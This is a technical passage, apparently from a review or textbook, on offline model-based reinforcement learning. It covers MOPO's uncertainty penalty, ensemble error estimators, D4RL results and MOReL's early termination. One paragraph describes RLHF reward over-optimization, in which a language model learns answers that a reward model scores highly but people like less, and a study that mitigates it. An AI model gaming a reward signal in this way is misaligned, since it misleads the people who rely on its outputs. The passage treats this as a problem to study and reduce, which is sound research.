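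The guarantee is useful only when u is very small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99 and the largest possible return is 100. A policy whose average u is 0.0005 per step has an exposure of 0.05, so its guaranteed shortfall is at most 2 × 99 × 0.05, or about 10. At an average u of 0.005, the bound is about 99, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

### How the penalty changes a choice

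Suppose the hopping robot chooses between two actions, leaving aside what happens later. A familiar action has a predicted reward of 0.5 and u = 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 0.9 and u = 0.5. The penalized rewards depend on λ as follows.

| λ | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −1.60 |
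| 99 | −4.45 | −48.60 |

The two penalized rewards are equal when 0.5 − 0.05λ = 0.9 − 0.5λ, which gives λ = 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. Below that value the policy takes the unfamiliar action, and above it the familiar one. Only the product λu matters, so a value of λ means little without the scale of u. An estimator that gave values of u half as large would move the switch to about 1.78.

At λ = 99 both rewards are negative. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) considers the extreme case, in which every true reward is positive and every penalized reward is negative. The lower bound still holds but is likely to be of little use. It may even be harmful where a fall ends the run, as it does for the hopping robot, because falling also ends the negative rewards. The best policy in the penalized model may then be to fall as soon as possible.

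Over many steps, bootstrapping carries each penalty back to the states that lead to it. Suppose the log contains a faster gait that earns 0.2 more per step, but the only way into it passes through three poorly covered states, each with a penalty of 2. The penalties lower the discounted return by about 6, while the faster gait raises it by about 19, so the policy should cross. If each penalty were 10, the policy should keep its current gait. Yu and colleagues see this weighing of penalties against later reward as an advantage over MOReL, a method from the same year that ends the imagined rollout once uncertainty passes a threshold.

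### The algorithm in practice

Apart from the penalty, MOPO is close to MBPO with the fixed log as its environment buffer. Yu and colleagues train seven networks on the log and keep the five that predict best on 1,000 held-out transitions. Rollouts last one or five steps on the D4RL logs, and the algorithm subtracts λu from each predicted reward before storing the transition. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy on batches of 256 transitions, 5% of which come from the log and keep their original rewards.

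The implemented penalty uses

u(s,a) = max over the ensemble of ‖Σ_i(s,a)‖_F,

where Σ_i is the spread that network i predicts for the next state and reward, and the norm combines the spreads of all the coordinates into one number. Yu and colleagues take the maximum over the networks, not the average, to be more cautious. They also apply spectral normalization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, to every layer except the one that outputs the variance.

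This estimator isn't admissible, and Yu and colleagues write that it "lacks theoretical guarantees". The predicted variance is meant to capture randomness in the environment, but the simulated robots have very little of it, so the variance the networks predict must come largely from their own fitting errors. That may be a useful signal near the data, but Chua and colleagues had already warned that predicted variance takes arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement between the networks did no better in Yu and colleagues' own comparison, though it would seem the more natural choice.

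The values of λ also come from outside the theory. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the derivation gives λ = 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. Hopper's expert earns 3,234 in a run of at most 1,000 steps, so its reward must reach at least 3.2 per step, and λ should be about 320 or more. The appendix lists these settings for the 12 benchmark logs:

| λ | Logs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | HalfCheetah random |
| 1 | HalfCheetah medium, mixed and medium-expert; Hopper random, mixed and medium-expert; Walker2d random and mixed |
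| 2 | Walker2d medium-expert |
| 5 | Hopper medium, Walker2d medium |

A ratio of 99 to 1 overstates what we know about the mismatch. The theoretical u is a share of probability between 0 and 1, whereas the implemented u is a spread in the units of the robot's state and can exceed 1. Yu and colleagues say that λ should be larger if the heuristic underestimates the true error and smaller if it overestimates it. We can't tell which is the case from the log alone, so for any given λ we don't know whether λu is large enough to make the penalized return a lower bound.

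According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a provably safe version would need a penalty on the order of the largest possible value for states and actions outside the data. That value is 100 for rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99. A single unfamiliar action would then cancel as much reward as a whole run could collect, so hardly any policy would leave the data, even though the model was meant to let policies do so.

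The algorithm also differs from the theorem in two other ways. The bound covers full-length runs in the model, while MOPO trains on much shorter rollouts and leaves the rest to a Q-network whose errors the bound doesn't account for. Yu and colleagues also chose λ and the rollout length separately for each log by testing the resulting policies in the true environment, a practice Fu and colleagues had objected to. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the whole situation a "breakdown between theory and practice". The theorem gives a reason to expect some penalty to help, but experiments are needed to show whether MOPO's does.

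### Results on the D4RL logs

Yu and colleagues ran MOPO and unpenalized MBPO on 12 D4RL logs, with six training runs for each. The last column below gives 2021 scores from Lu and colleagues, who searched for better settings on the same version of the logs. All three columns are early results, and each score is followed by its standard deviation.

| Robot | Log | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO (2020) | Re-tuned (2021) |
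|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | random | 30.7 ± 3.9 | 35.4 ± 2.5 | 31.7 ± 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah | medium | 28.3 ± 22.7 | 42.3 ± 1.6 | 45.7 ± 2.6 |
| HalfCheetah | mixed | 47.3 ± 12.6 | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 58.0 ± 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | medium-expert | 9.7 ± 9.5 | 63.3 ± 38.0 | 104.2 ± 5.7 |
| Hopper | random | 4.5 ± 6.0 | 11.7 ± 0.4 | 12.1 ± 0.2 |
| Hopper | medium | 4.9 ± 3.3 | 28.0 ± 12.4 | 69.3 ± 15.2 |
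| Hopper | mixed | 49.8 ± 30.4 | 67.5 ± 24.7 | 90.8 ± 11.1 |
| Hopper | medium-expert | 56.0 ± 34.5 | 23.7 ± 6.0 | 105.8 ± 1.2 |
| Walker2d | random | 8.6 ± 8.1 | 13.6 ± 2.6 | 21.7 ± 0.1 |
| Walker2d | medium | 12.7 ± 7.6 | 17.8 ± 19.3 | 79.7 ± 2.3 |
| Walker2d | mixed | 22.2 ± 12.7 | 39.0 ± 9.6 | 65.8 ± 17.4 |
| Walker2d | medium-expert | 7.6 ± 3.7 | 44.6 ± 12.9 | 97.1 ± 4.9 |
| Average | | 23.5 | 36.7 | 65.2 |

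The penalty raised the mean score on 11 of the 12 logs. Several of the gains are small compared with the spread between runs, but the largest, on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log, is more than 50 points. MOPO had the highest mean in the 2020 comparison on six logs, including all three mixed ones. It did poorly on the medium logs, scoring 17.8 on Walker2d against 81.3 for BRAC-v, a method without a dynamics model that penalizes the policy for departing from the logged behaviour.

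The penalty appears to have lowered the score on Hopper's medium-expert dataset, where MOPO scored 23.7 and unpenalized MBPO scored 56.0. Cloning the logged actions scored 111.9. The theorem implies that a policy trained with an admissible penalty should do about as well as the policies that generated the data, so this result shows that the guarantee doesn't carry over to the implemented version.

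Lu and colleagues' re-tuning suggests that the problem here was the settings, not the form of the penalty. Their search kept the largest predicted variance as u for this log but changed λ from 1 to about 39, the rollout length from 5 steps to 43, and the number of networks from 7 to 12, and the score rose to 105.8. Because all three settings changed together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the larger penalty. The search also scored each candidate in the true environment, so these figures show what the penalty can achieve with good settings, not what an engineer with only a log should expect.

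### Tasks that require leaving the data

The rewards in the D4RL logs are for the same behaviour that the logging policy was learning. To test whether MOPO could do something new, Yu and colleagues built two tasks from logs of one behaviour and rewards for another. For halfcheetah-jump, they recorded the whole training history of a policy learning to run and recalculated every reward with a large bonus for height, so that the best policy would run and jump. For ant-angle, they took logs of the four-legged Ant learning to run straight ahead and rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees.

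| Return | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|
| Average logged run | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best logged run | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| Best method without a dynamics model | 1,070 | 2,333 |
| MBPO, no penalty | 2,971 ± 1,262 | 14 ± 66 |
| MOPO | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |

On the jumping task, MOPO earned more than twice the return of the best run in the log. Unpenalized MBPO also beat that run, though with far more variation, so much of the gain comes from having a model at all. On ant-angle, the penalty accounts for nearly all of MOPO's return, since the policy earned almost nothing without it. But MOPO beat the best logged run by only 9% on this task, and BRAC-v came within 200 points of MOPO. The paper's claim that MOPO exceeds the best logged run by a significant margin fits the jumping task better than ant-angle.

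In these two tasks, Yu and colleagues generated the imagined rollouts with uniformly random actions instead of the policy's own, because this worked better. They suggest that random actions explore unfamiliar states more widely. Using random actions is another departure from the theory, which averages u over the states and actions that the policy visits.

They also asked the Ant to run at sharper angles, using the same approach.

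| Angle | Best logged run | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2,312 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| 45° | 3,169 | 2,571 ± 598 |
| 60° | 1,954 | 841 ± 1,104 |
| 90° | 839 | −503 ± 803 |

At 60 degrees MOPO did no better than the average logged run, and at 90 degrees it lost reward. A penalty can steer the policy away from places where the model is unreliable, but it can't help the policy earn a high reward if that is only possible in those places.

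Results were similar on a simulated HIV treatment task, where the policy set doses of two drugs. The log came from the first 200,000 steps of training an online agent. MOPO earned 13,485 on average, about twice the logged average of 6,747 but less than the best logged run's 15,986. The online agent, which could try its own doses in the simulator, earned 25,716.

### How later methods score

Within a year of MOPO, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on it, dropped the uncertainty penalty in *COMBO*. They argued that such methods assume an oracle for the model's error but in practice rely on heuristics that can be unreliable. COMBO instead lowers the Q-network's estimates on imagined states and actions and raises them on logged ones. It averaged 64.1 on the 12 logs, compared with 36.7 published for MOPO and 65.2 for the re-tuned penalty. The comparison is uneven because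 Yu, Kumar and colleagues chose COMBO's settings without test runs in the simulator.

Most later papers use a newer version of the logs, v2, which contains better-performing behaviour, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces NEUBAY, which subtracts no penalty by default, and collects v2 results from many methods. The table below compares NEUBAY with MOPO, VIPO (2025) and MOBILE, the method from the 2023 paper that criticised MOPO's bound as loose.

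| Method | HalfCheetah medium-expert | Hopper medium-expert | Average of 12 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 90.8 | 81.6 | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 108.2 | 112.6 | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | 109.5 | 114.8 | 80.1 |
| VIPO | 110.0 | 113.2 | 83.6 |

MOPO's average is almost double its published 2020 figure, and its score on Hopper's medium-expert log has risen from 23.7 to 81.6. Better data probably explains part of the increase, and different settings and code may explain some of the rest. The quality of the dynamics model also matters. *VIPO* reports notable improvements from replacing MOPO's dynamics model while keeping its policy training unchanged.

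MOPO is still used as a baseline in 2026, but its reported scores vary widely between papers. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay log, *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 50.9 for MOPO with a standard deviation of 20, while Ni and colleagues report 72.1. In the 2026 paper, the new method scores 48.9, slightly below MOPO, but with a standard deviation of 0.8. An engineer who can train and deploy only one policy might reasonably prefer the steadier method.

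## Estimating where the model is wrong

MOPO's lower bound requires an admissible error estimator. No one can verify from logged data alone that an estimator is admissible, so every practical method uses a computable substitute, usually derived from an ensemble of dynamics models.

### Formulas for u(s,a)

Suppose the ensemble has N networks. For a given state and action, network i predicts a bell curve for the next state, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and μ̄ is the average of the N means. A robot's state has many coordinates, so μ_i, σ_i and μ̄ are vectors, and ‖·‖ is a vector's Euclidean length.

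The maximum learned variance is MOPO's estimate:

u = max_i ‖σ_i‖.

It is large wherever at least one network predicts a wide range of outcomes, whether or not the networks agree with each other.

The spread of the ensemble means ignores the widths of the curves and compares their centres. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the common form

u = (1/N) Σ_i ‖μ_i − μ̄‖²,

and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) also uses the variance across members. MOReL takes the largest distance between any two of the means, max ‖μ_i − μ_j‖.

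Total ensemble variance combines the widths and the centres. For each coordinate it is

(1/N) Σ_i (σ_i² + μ_i²) − μ̄² = (1/N) Σ_i σ_i² + (1/N) Σ_i (μ_i − μ̄)².

The ensemble's total variance is the average learned variance, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of the means, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Its square root is the ensemble standard deviation.

The leave-one-out divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction of one randomly chosen network and a single Gaussian that merges the predictions of the others. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the chosen network puts probability where the others put little. A related estimate draws a next state from one network and takes the variance of the log probabilities that each network assigns to it.

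Suppose three networks predict how far the hopping robot will lean after its next step. Their means are 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0 degrees, and their standard deviations are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The average mean is 1.4, so the variance of the means is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.19, and their standard deviation is 0.43. The average learned variance is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.10. The total variance is therefore about 0.28, and the ensemble standard deviation is 0.53.

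The last column below is for a landing on loose gravel, where all three networks predict a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Estimate | Networks disagree | Networks agree that the outcome is random |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum learned standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.43 | 0 |
| Largest gap between two means | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.53 | 0.50 |
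| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.8, 0.9 or 5.6 | 0 |
| Variance of log-probabilities | 1.3 for a draw of 1.2; 9.5 for a draw of 2.0 | 0 |

MOPO's estimate is higher for the gravel, although more data would not improve the prediction there. The last two estimates depend heavily on chance. The leave-one-out divergence is 5.6 if the random pick is the third network and below 1 otherwise.

### How closely the estimates track real errors

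Lu and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' actual errors. In a transfer test, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL log and measured its errors on other logs of the same robot, recorded under different policies. The simulated robots have deterministic dynamics, so the error is the squared distance between the prediction and the single correct outcome.

In another test, they reproduced exploitation by training policies inside the model for 500 iterations with no penalty and keeping the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They recorded these policies' imagined runs, loaded each imagined state and action into MuJoCo, and compared the simulator's next state with the model's.

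The table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and the error. The correlation is 1 if the estimate ranks the predictions correctly from most to least accurate, and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the error.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploited | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum learned variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
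| Largest gap between means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-probabilities | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation ranked first or tied for first in every column, though its lead over MOPO's and MOReL's estimates was small. The two estimates that compare whole probability distributions did badly. Lu and colleagues point out that the log-probability estimate came from a method with a smoother internal state, and that the divergence estimate came from online learning, which had much less data.

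On HalfCheetah, all of the useful estimates became markedly worse on the exploiting policies, which are the ones the penalty is meant to handle. This did not happen on Hopper.

The penalty also needs to be roughly the right size, because the algorithm subtracts λu from the reward. On the exploiting policies, the four better estimates had Pearson correlations with the error of between 0.42 and 0.55. Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to linear, so these values suggest that the error often does not double when u does.

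The median error over 30,000 imagined runs generally rose with each step, but errors within a single run tended to come in spikes, after which predictions could become accurate again. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well each uncertainty estimate detected the worst 1% of predictions. Given one prediction from the worst 1% and one from the rest, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the worse one 93% of the time. But the rest are 99 times as common, so many predictions flagged for a high standard deviation are still false alarms. The average precision, which is the share of flagged predictions that are in the worst 1%, averaged over possible thresholds, was 0.25. Random flagging would score about 0.01.

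The estimates were worse at detecting distance from the data, measured from each imagined state and action to the nearest one in the log. The figure corresponding to that 93% was 79% for the most distant 10% of cases and 90% for the 10% with the largest errors. In one Hopper run, the model was accurate at some points far from the log and wrong at others that closely resembled its training data, so staying near the data doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Lu and colleagues think the accuracy far from the log may help explain why model-based methods work, because a policy can use accurate predictions about unfamiliar situations.

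### Ensemble size, rollout length and λ

The size of u depends on the number of networks, and so does the effect of a given λ. If the networks' means for one coordinate are independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest gap between two of them averages 2.7 standard deviations for 7 networks and 3.5 for 15. Going from 7 to 15 networks therefore raises a penalty based on this gap by 28% with λ unchanged, while the standard deviation of the means rises by only about 7%. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in trained ensembles, where estimates based on a maximum shifted most and the ensemble standard deviation and variance shifted least.

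Adding networks to the ensemble raised the correlation between estimated uncertainty and true error in some settings and lowered it in others, depending on the robot, the logged data and the uncertainty formula. MOPO generates transitions with its five best networks but computes the penalty with all seven, while MOReL uses four for both. Lu and colleagues recommend tuning the number used for the penalty.

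Lu and colleagues' automated search over formula, λ, rollout length and ensemble size chose the total ensemble variance or its square root on 9 of the 12 logs, and MOPO's maximum learned variance on the other three. The chosen λ ranged from 0.21 to 39, the rollout length from 5 to 47 steps, and the number of networks from 6 to 13. They conclude that long rollouts work if the penalty rises when the model's error spikes, since long rollouts give the policy more data on its own behaviour. The individual results fit this loosely. The search chose a λ of 37 with 42-step rollouts for Hopper's medium log, but a λ of 2.5 with 47-step rollouts for Walker2d's mixed log. It trained each candidate only once, so some of this variation is probably noise.

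In a simpler experiment with more of the settings fixed, Lu and colleagues used the ensemble standard deviation, ten networks and 20-step rollouts on every log. They adjusted λ automatically during training, using a single target for the size of λu. This averaged 49.0 on the 12 logs, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO with settings tuned separately for each robot and log.

Two uncertainty estimates can rank model errors almost equally well and still lead to different policies. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a tenfold difference in standard deviation becomes a hundredfold difference in variance. Using the variance therefore penalizes the worst predictions far more heavily, relative to the rest. Lu and colleagues never got high scores on Hopper with the variance, but it brought significant gains on HalfCheetah.

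### A penalty that uses the true error

In simulation, researchers can compute the model's true error and use it as the penalty, which shows how much a better error estimate could help. Yu and colleagues did this with MOPO. The figures below are raw returns, not D4RL scores. The "disagreement" penalty is the largest distance between any network's mean and the average of all the networks' means.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed log | Walker2d, mixed log | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
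|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |
| Learned variance (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

Using the true model error as the penalty gave a 9% higher return than MOPO's estimate on the mixed HalfCheetah dataset and a 5% lower return on the HalfCheetah jumping task. Yu and colleagues conclude that their estimate is effective, since little is left to gain. They couldn't recover the true error for Walker2d or ant-angle, so the comparison doesn't show how much a perfect estimate would add on those tasks.

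The jumping result also suggests that the true error isn't the ideal penalty, since even an exact distance between states can overstate the value gap G.

### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

The spread of an ensemble can reveal only the errors on which its members differ. If y is the true next state in an environment without randomness, then for each coordinate

(1/N) Σ_i (μ_i − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/N) Σ_i (μ_i − μ̄)².

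The networks' average squared error equals the squared error of their average prediction plus the spread of their means. The squared error of the average prediction can't be negative, so the spread is never larger than the average squared error. MOPO's theorem requires the opposite inequality, with an estimate that is never smaller than the error.

In the worked example, the spread of the means was 0.19. If the robot's true lean is 1.4 degrees, the average squared error is also 0.19. If the robot instead tips to 5 degrees, the average squared error is 13.1, but the spread is still 0.19. A larger λ would correct for this if the spread underestimated the error by about the same factor everywhere, but a λ large enough for the second case would penalize the first about 70 times too heavily.

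Ensemble members are likely to share errors. Resampling the log doesn't prevent this, because no resampled copy contains a kind of landing that the log lacks. The networks also have the same architecture and training procedure, so they can extend a trend in the same way. Suppose every logged landing was within 10 degrees of upright and the foot always gripped. At 30 degrees the foot would slide, but all the networks may predict that it grips and that recovery is fast. The predicted reward is then high and u is low, so a policy trained on r − λu moves towards such landings. The penalty removes only the overrated actions on which the networks disagree.

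An uncertainty estimate can correlate well with model error overall and still be lowest where the error is largest. For example, if an estimate ranks 990 of 1,000 actions perfectly by error but gives its ten lowest values to the ten actions with the largest errors, its rank correlation with error is still 0.94. A policy that chose actions at random would rarely pick one of those ten, but training a policy to maximize predicted reward may lead it to them.

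Direct tests of whether uncertainty estimates track the errors of dynamics models give mixed results. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states the usual assumption, that error away from the data typically correlates highly with epistemic uncertainty. Lu and colleagues' transfer results, with correlations near 0.8, support this for simulated robots whose states are short lists of numbers. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested models that predict learned features of future observations, measuring disagreement among five versions trained from different random seeds. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when actions were random. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the later actions separately,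 and disagreement became a worse estimate of error as either moved away from the data. Combining disagreement with a score for closeness to the data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. The language model can learn answers that score well but that people like less. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, subtract the standard deviation across an ensemble of reward models from the reward, much like the disagreement penalty in MOPO. To save computation, they gave all members the same large network and trained a separate small set of adjustments (a LoRA) for each. The members' scores were then too alike to signal uncertainty,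 and the paper cites similar findings from 2022 and 2023 for ensembles made by other kinds of fine-tuning. They therefore added a training term that rewards the members for having different adjustments. They report that the penalty then reduced over-optimization on summarization and question-answering, although they judged this with another, stronger reward model, not with people. The added term makes the members differ, but not necessarily where they are wrong.

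### Distance to the data and effects on value

Newer estimates use information that the spread of predicted states lacks. *SUMO* (2024) defines uncertainty as the cross entropy between the model's dynamics and the true dynamics, which is high when the model predicts transitions that are improbable in reality. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them by searching for a sample's nearest neighbours in the recorded data, which are far away where the data are thin. Unlike an ensemble, this search does not depend on several networks making different mistakes. The paper reports better uncertainty estimates than ensembles give and higher scores for several existing algorithms. However, the distance depends on how one weighs a centimetre of height against a degree of lean, and it would needlessly penalize a policy in cases like those Lu and colleagues found, where predictions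 far from the recorded data were accurate.

Another approach, used by MOBILE, is to penalize disagreement between the value targets that different ensemble members produce. If three networks predict foot positions 5 cm apart, and each position has a value of 80, the disagreement is harmless. If they predict almost the same lean, but two of the predicted states have a value of 80 and the third leads to a fall and has a value of 0, the values have a standard deviation of about 38. A penalty based only on disagreement between predicted states would be larger in the first case, even though the second is riskier.

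Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, worked out how such uncertainty adds up over a whole run. They treat the dynamics as unknown, with a probability for each possible model given the data, so the value of a state is uncertain too. Its variance U(s) follows a recursion like the one for values:

U(s) = γ² ℓ(s) + γ² · E[U(s′)].

E averages over next states under the average model. The local term ℓ(s) is the variance of the next state's value under that average model, minus the part due to randomness within the individual models. For deterministic models and policies, it is the variance of the next state's value across models.

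An earlier recursion used a larger local term and gave only an upper bound on the variance. In a small example with four possible models, that bound is 21.3, while the true variance is 15.7. For a penalty, overestimating uncertainty is safer than underestimating it, but an unnecessarily large estimate discourages good policies.

The exact result assumes that a run never returns to the same state and that uncertainty is independent across states. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so its errors are not independent. Luis and colleagues built their estimate for online exploration, where the policy seeks out uncertainty instead of avoiding it. If the possible models come from an ensemble, errors shared by its members do not show up in U either.

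### Calibrating the scale

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches the actual errors. Conformal prediction achieves this for a chosen error rate by measuring a model's errors on data held back from training. If 90% of the held-back errors are below 10, then a margin of 10 will cover about 90% of new cases of the same kind, whatever the distribution of the errors.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies this to an ensemble of value functions, with no dynamics model. For each held-back transition, he measures the gap between V(s) and the target r + γV(s′), using the ensemble's average values. He takes a high quantile q of these gaps and sets

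u(s) = (standard deviation of the ensemble's values at s) / q.

With q = 10, a spread of 5 gives u = 0.5 and a spread of 20 gives u = 2. When u is above 1, the algorithm treats the state as poorly covered and values it more cautiously. Dividing by q puts the spreads for robots with large and small returns on the same scale, which would also make λ easier to choose.

Upadhyay states that this rescales the estimate globally and gives no guarantee for any particular state. The conformal guarantee covers cases like the held-back ones, which come from the log, but a policy's risk lies in cases unlike those in the log. Dividing by q also leaves the order of the states unchanged, so a badly modelled state with low disagreement still ranks near the bottom in estimated uncertainty.

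In his single-run tests on Hopper's medium-replay log, removing the rescaling lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. In the main results, the score on the same log is 101.6, averaged over three runs, one of which used the same random seed. If that run scored 59.3, the other two must have averaged about 123, so the two sets of scores probably come from different scoring procedures. The method also subtracts a multiple κ of the ensemble's spread from its value targets, and the best κ still differed between logs.

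### Uncertainty from generative models

A Gaussian network predicts one bell curve, so if a robot's foot either grips or slides, the curve's centre lies between the two outcomes, in a state that never occurs. Generative models, which turn random noise into sample predictions, can represent both outcomes. But they don't output a standard deviation, so MOPO's formula does not apply to them.

*Diffusion World Model* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which makes each prediction by removing noise in many small steps. Training several of these models would take too much compute, so the paper replaces the ensemble with a measure similar to MOReL's.

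Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, use a generator that needs only one step. It receives the state, the action and a random input z, and outputs a next state and reward. In training, it produces a handful of candidates for each recorded transition, and the algorithm adjusts the network to bring only the closest candidate nearer to the recorded outcome. Recorded grips and slides therefore each keep a candidate near them, and no averaging takes place. To estimate uncertainty, the algorithm draws several values of z for each of K such generators and takes the standard deviation σ of all the predictions. The variance splits into

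σ² = Var_k[average over z] + average over k of Var_z.

The first part is disagreement between generators and the second is randomness within each, as in the total ensemble variance. With K = 1 the first part is zero, so even many samples reflect only the randomness that the one model has learned. A single generator trained without any slides can predict a grip every time, giving σ = 0. WIMLE therefore keeps an ensemble, which is practical because its generator is fast.

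WIMLE multiplies each imagined transition's contribution to the Q-network's training error by 1/(σ + 1), rather than subtracting σ from the reward. A transition with σ = 3 therefore counts a quarter as much as one with σ = 0. Aghabozorgi and colleagues prove that any positive weights leave the correct solution for Q unchanged, which they count as an advantage. It plausibly is one in their 40 online tasks, where fresh experience corrects the model, but it would be a weakness on a fixed log. If the only transitions that show a steep forward lean are imagined and overrated, giving them a quarter of the weight slows the Q-network's learning of the inflated value but doesn't prevent it.

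## Ending imagined rollouts early

Penalizing a doubtful transition or giving it a smaller weight still leaves it in the training data. Other defences stop the imagined rollout when the policy reaches a state and action where the model's predictions are too uncertain. These methods need a rule for when to stop and a value for the part of the rollout that is cut off.

### A model that ends at the edge of the data

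*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the engineer can guarantee that the model's prediction is within a total variation distance α of the truth. A pair counts as unknown if the logged data doesn't support that guarantee, even if the model happens to be accurate there.

They then add a HALT state to the learned model. A run continues as the model predicts from a known pair, but an unknown pair sends it to HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every later step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1 and γ is 0.99, HALT has a value of −100, the lowest return possible. Any planning algorithm can then search for the best policy in this altered model.

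Nobody can compute the true distance from a log, so the practical version uses disagreement in an ensemble:

1. Train four networks on the log, each from different random weights and with the data in a different order.
2. For every logged pair, find the largest distance between any two of the networks' predictions. Take the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the log.
3. Set the threshold at the mean plus β standard deviations.
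4. Run the policy inside the model for up to 400 or 500 steps. If the disagreement passes the threshold, end the run there with a large negative reward, 50 below the lowest reward in the log for Hopper and 100 below it for Ant.
5. Use the imagined runs to improve the policy with natural policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly according to the returns it earned, and repeat from step 4.

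At the largest β that Kidambi and colleagues considered, the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the log, so every logged pair counts as known. At β = 0 it equals the average disagreement, and many logged pairs count as unknown. They tuned β separately for each log by running policies in the true environment, the practice that Fu and colleagues had objected to.

### What MOReL guarantees

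Let J_p(π) be a policy's return in the model with the HALT state, and suppose that the engineer knows how runs begin. With rewards between −1 and 1 and κ = 1, Kidambi and colleagues prove that

J_p(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γα/(1−γ)²,

J_p(π) ≥ J(π) − 2γα/(1−γ)² − 2/(1−γ) · E[γ^T],

where T is the number of steps before the policy first meets an unknown pair in the true environment.

The α term comes from running the model and the true environment side by side. At each known state-action pair, the two can produce the same next state with probability at least 1−α, so the probability that they have diverged by step t is at most about tα. After they diverge, their rewards differ by at most 2 per step, so the expected difference at step t is at most about 2tα. The discounted sum of these differences is 2γα/(1−γ)², which is 19,800α at γ = 0.99. With α = 0.0005, the model can therefore overestimate a policy's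 value by up to about 10, where values range from −100 to 100.

The term with T accounts for reaching an unknown state-action pair, where the model assigns −100 and the true environment might have given as much as 100. The discount γ^T shrinks this gap of up to 200 more the later the pair is reached.

The learned policy's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most twice the α term, plus the T term for the optimal policy, plus any planner error. If the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 10, the T term is about 181 and the guarantee is almost uninformative. If it first reaches one at step 300, the T term is about 10. With enough data, the policy that recorded the log never reaches an unknown pair, so the learned policy should do about as well as that policy or better. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also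 has to learn the reward.

Kidambi and colleagues also show that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Their example is a corridor with a reward at the far end and three actions at each point, only one of which leads onwards. The log records the first step, one step back, and what happens at the far end, but nothing in between. At γ = 0.99 the optimal policy crosses the corridor in 46 steps. Any policy learned from the log takes at least 10,000 steps on average, because it has to guess which action to take at nearly every point.

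### Results on the logs

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on the same 12 D4RL logs used to test MOPO. The table averages their published scores over the four logs for each robot. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has no dynamics model and lowers the Q-network's estimates for actions that the log doesn't contain.

| Robot | MOReL | MOPO (2020) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
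| Hopper | 87.8 | 32.7 | 64.3 |
| Walker2d | 65.1 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| All 12 logs | 64.4 | 36.6 | 54.9 |

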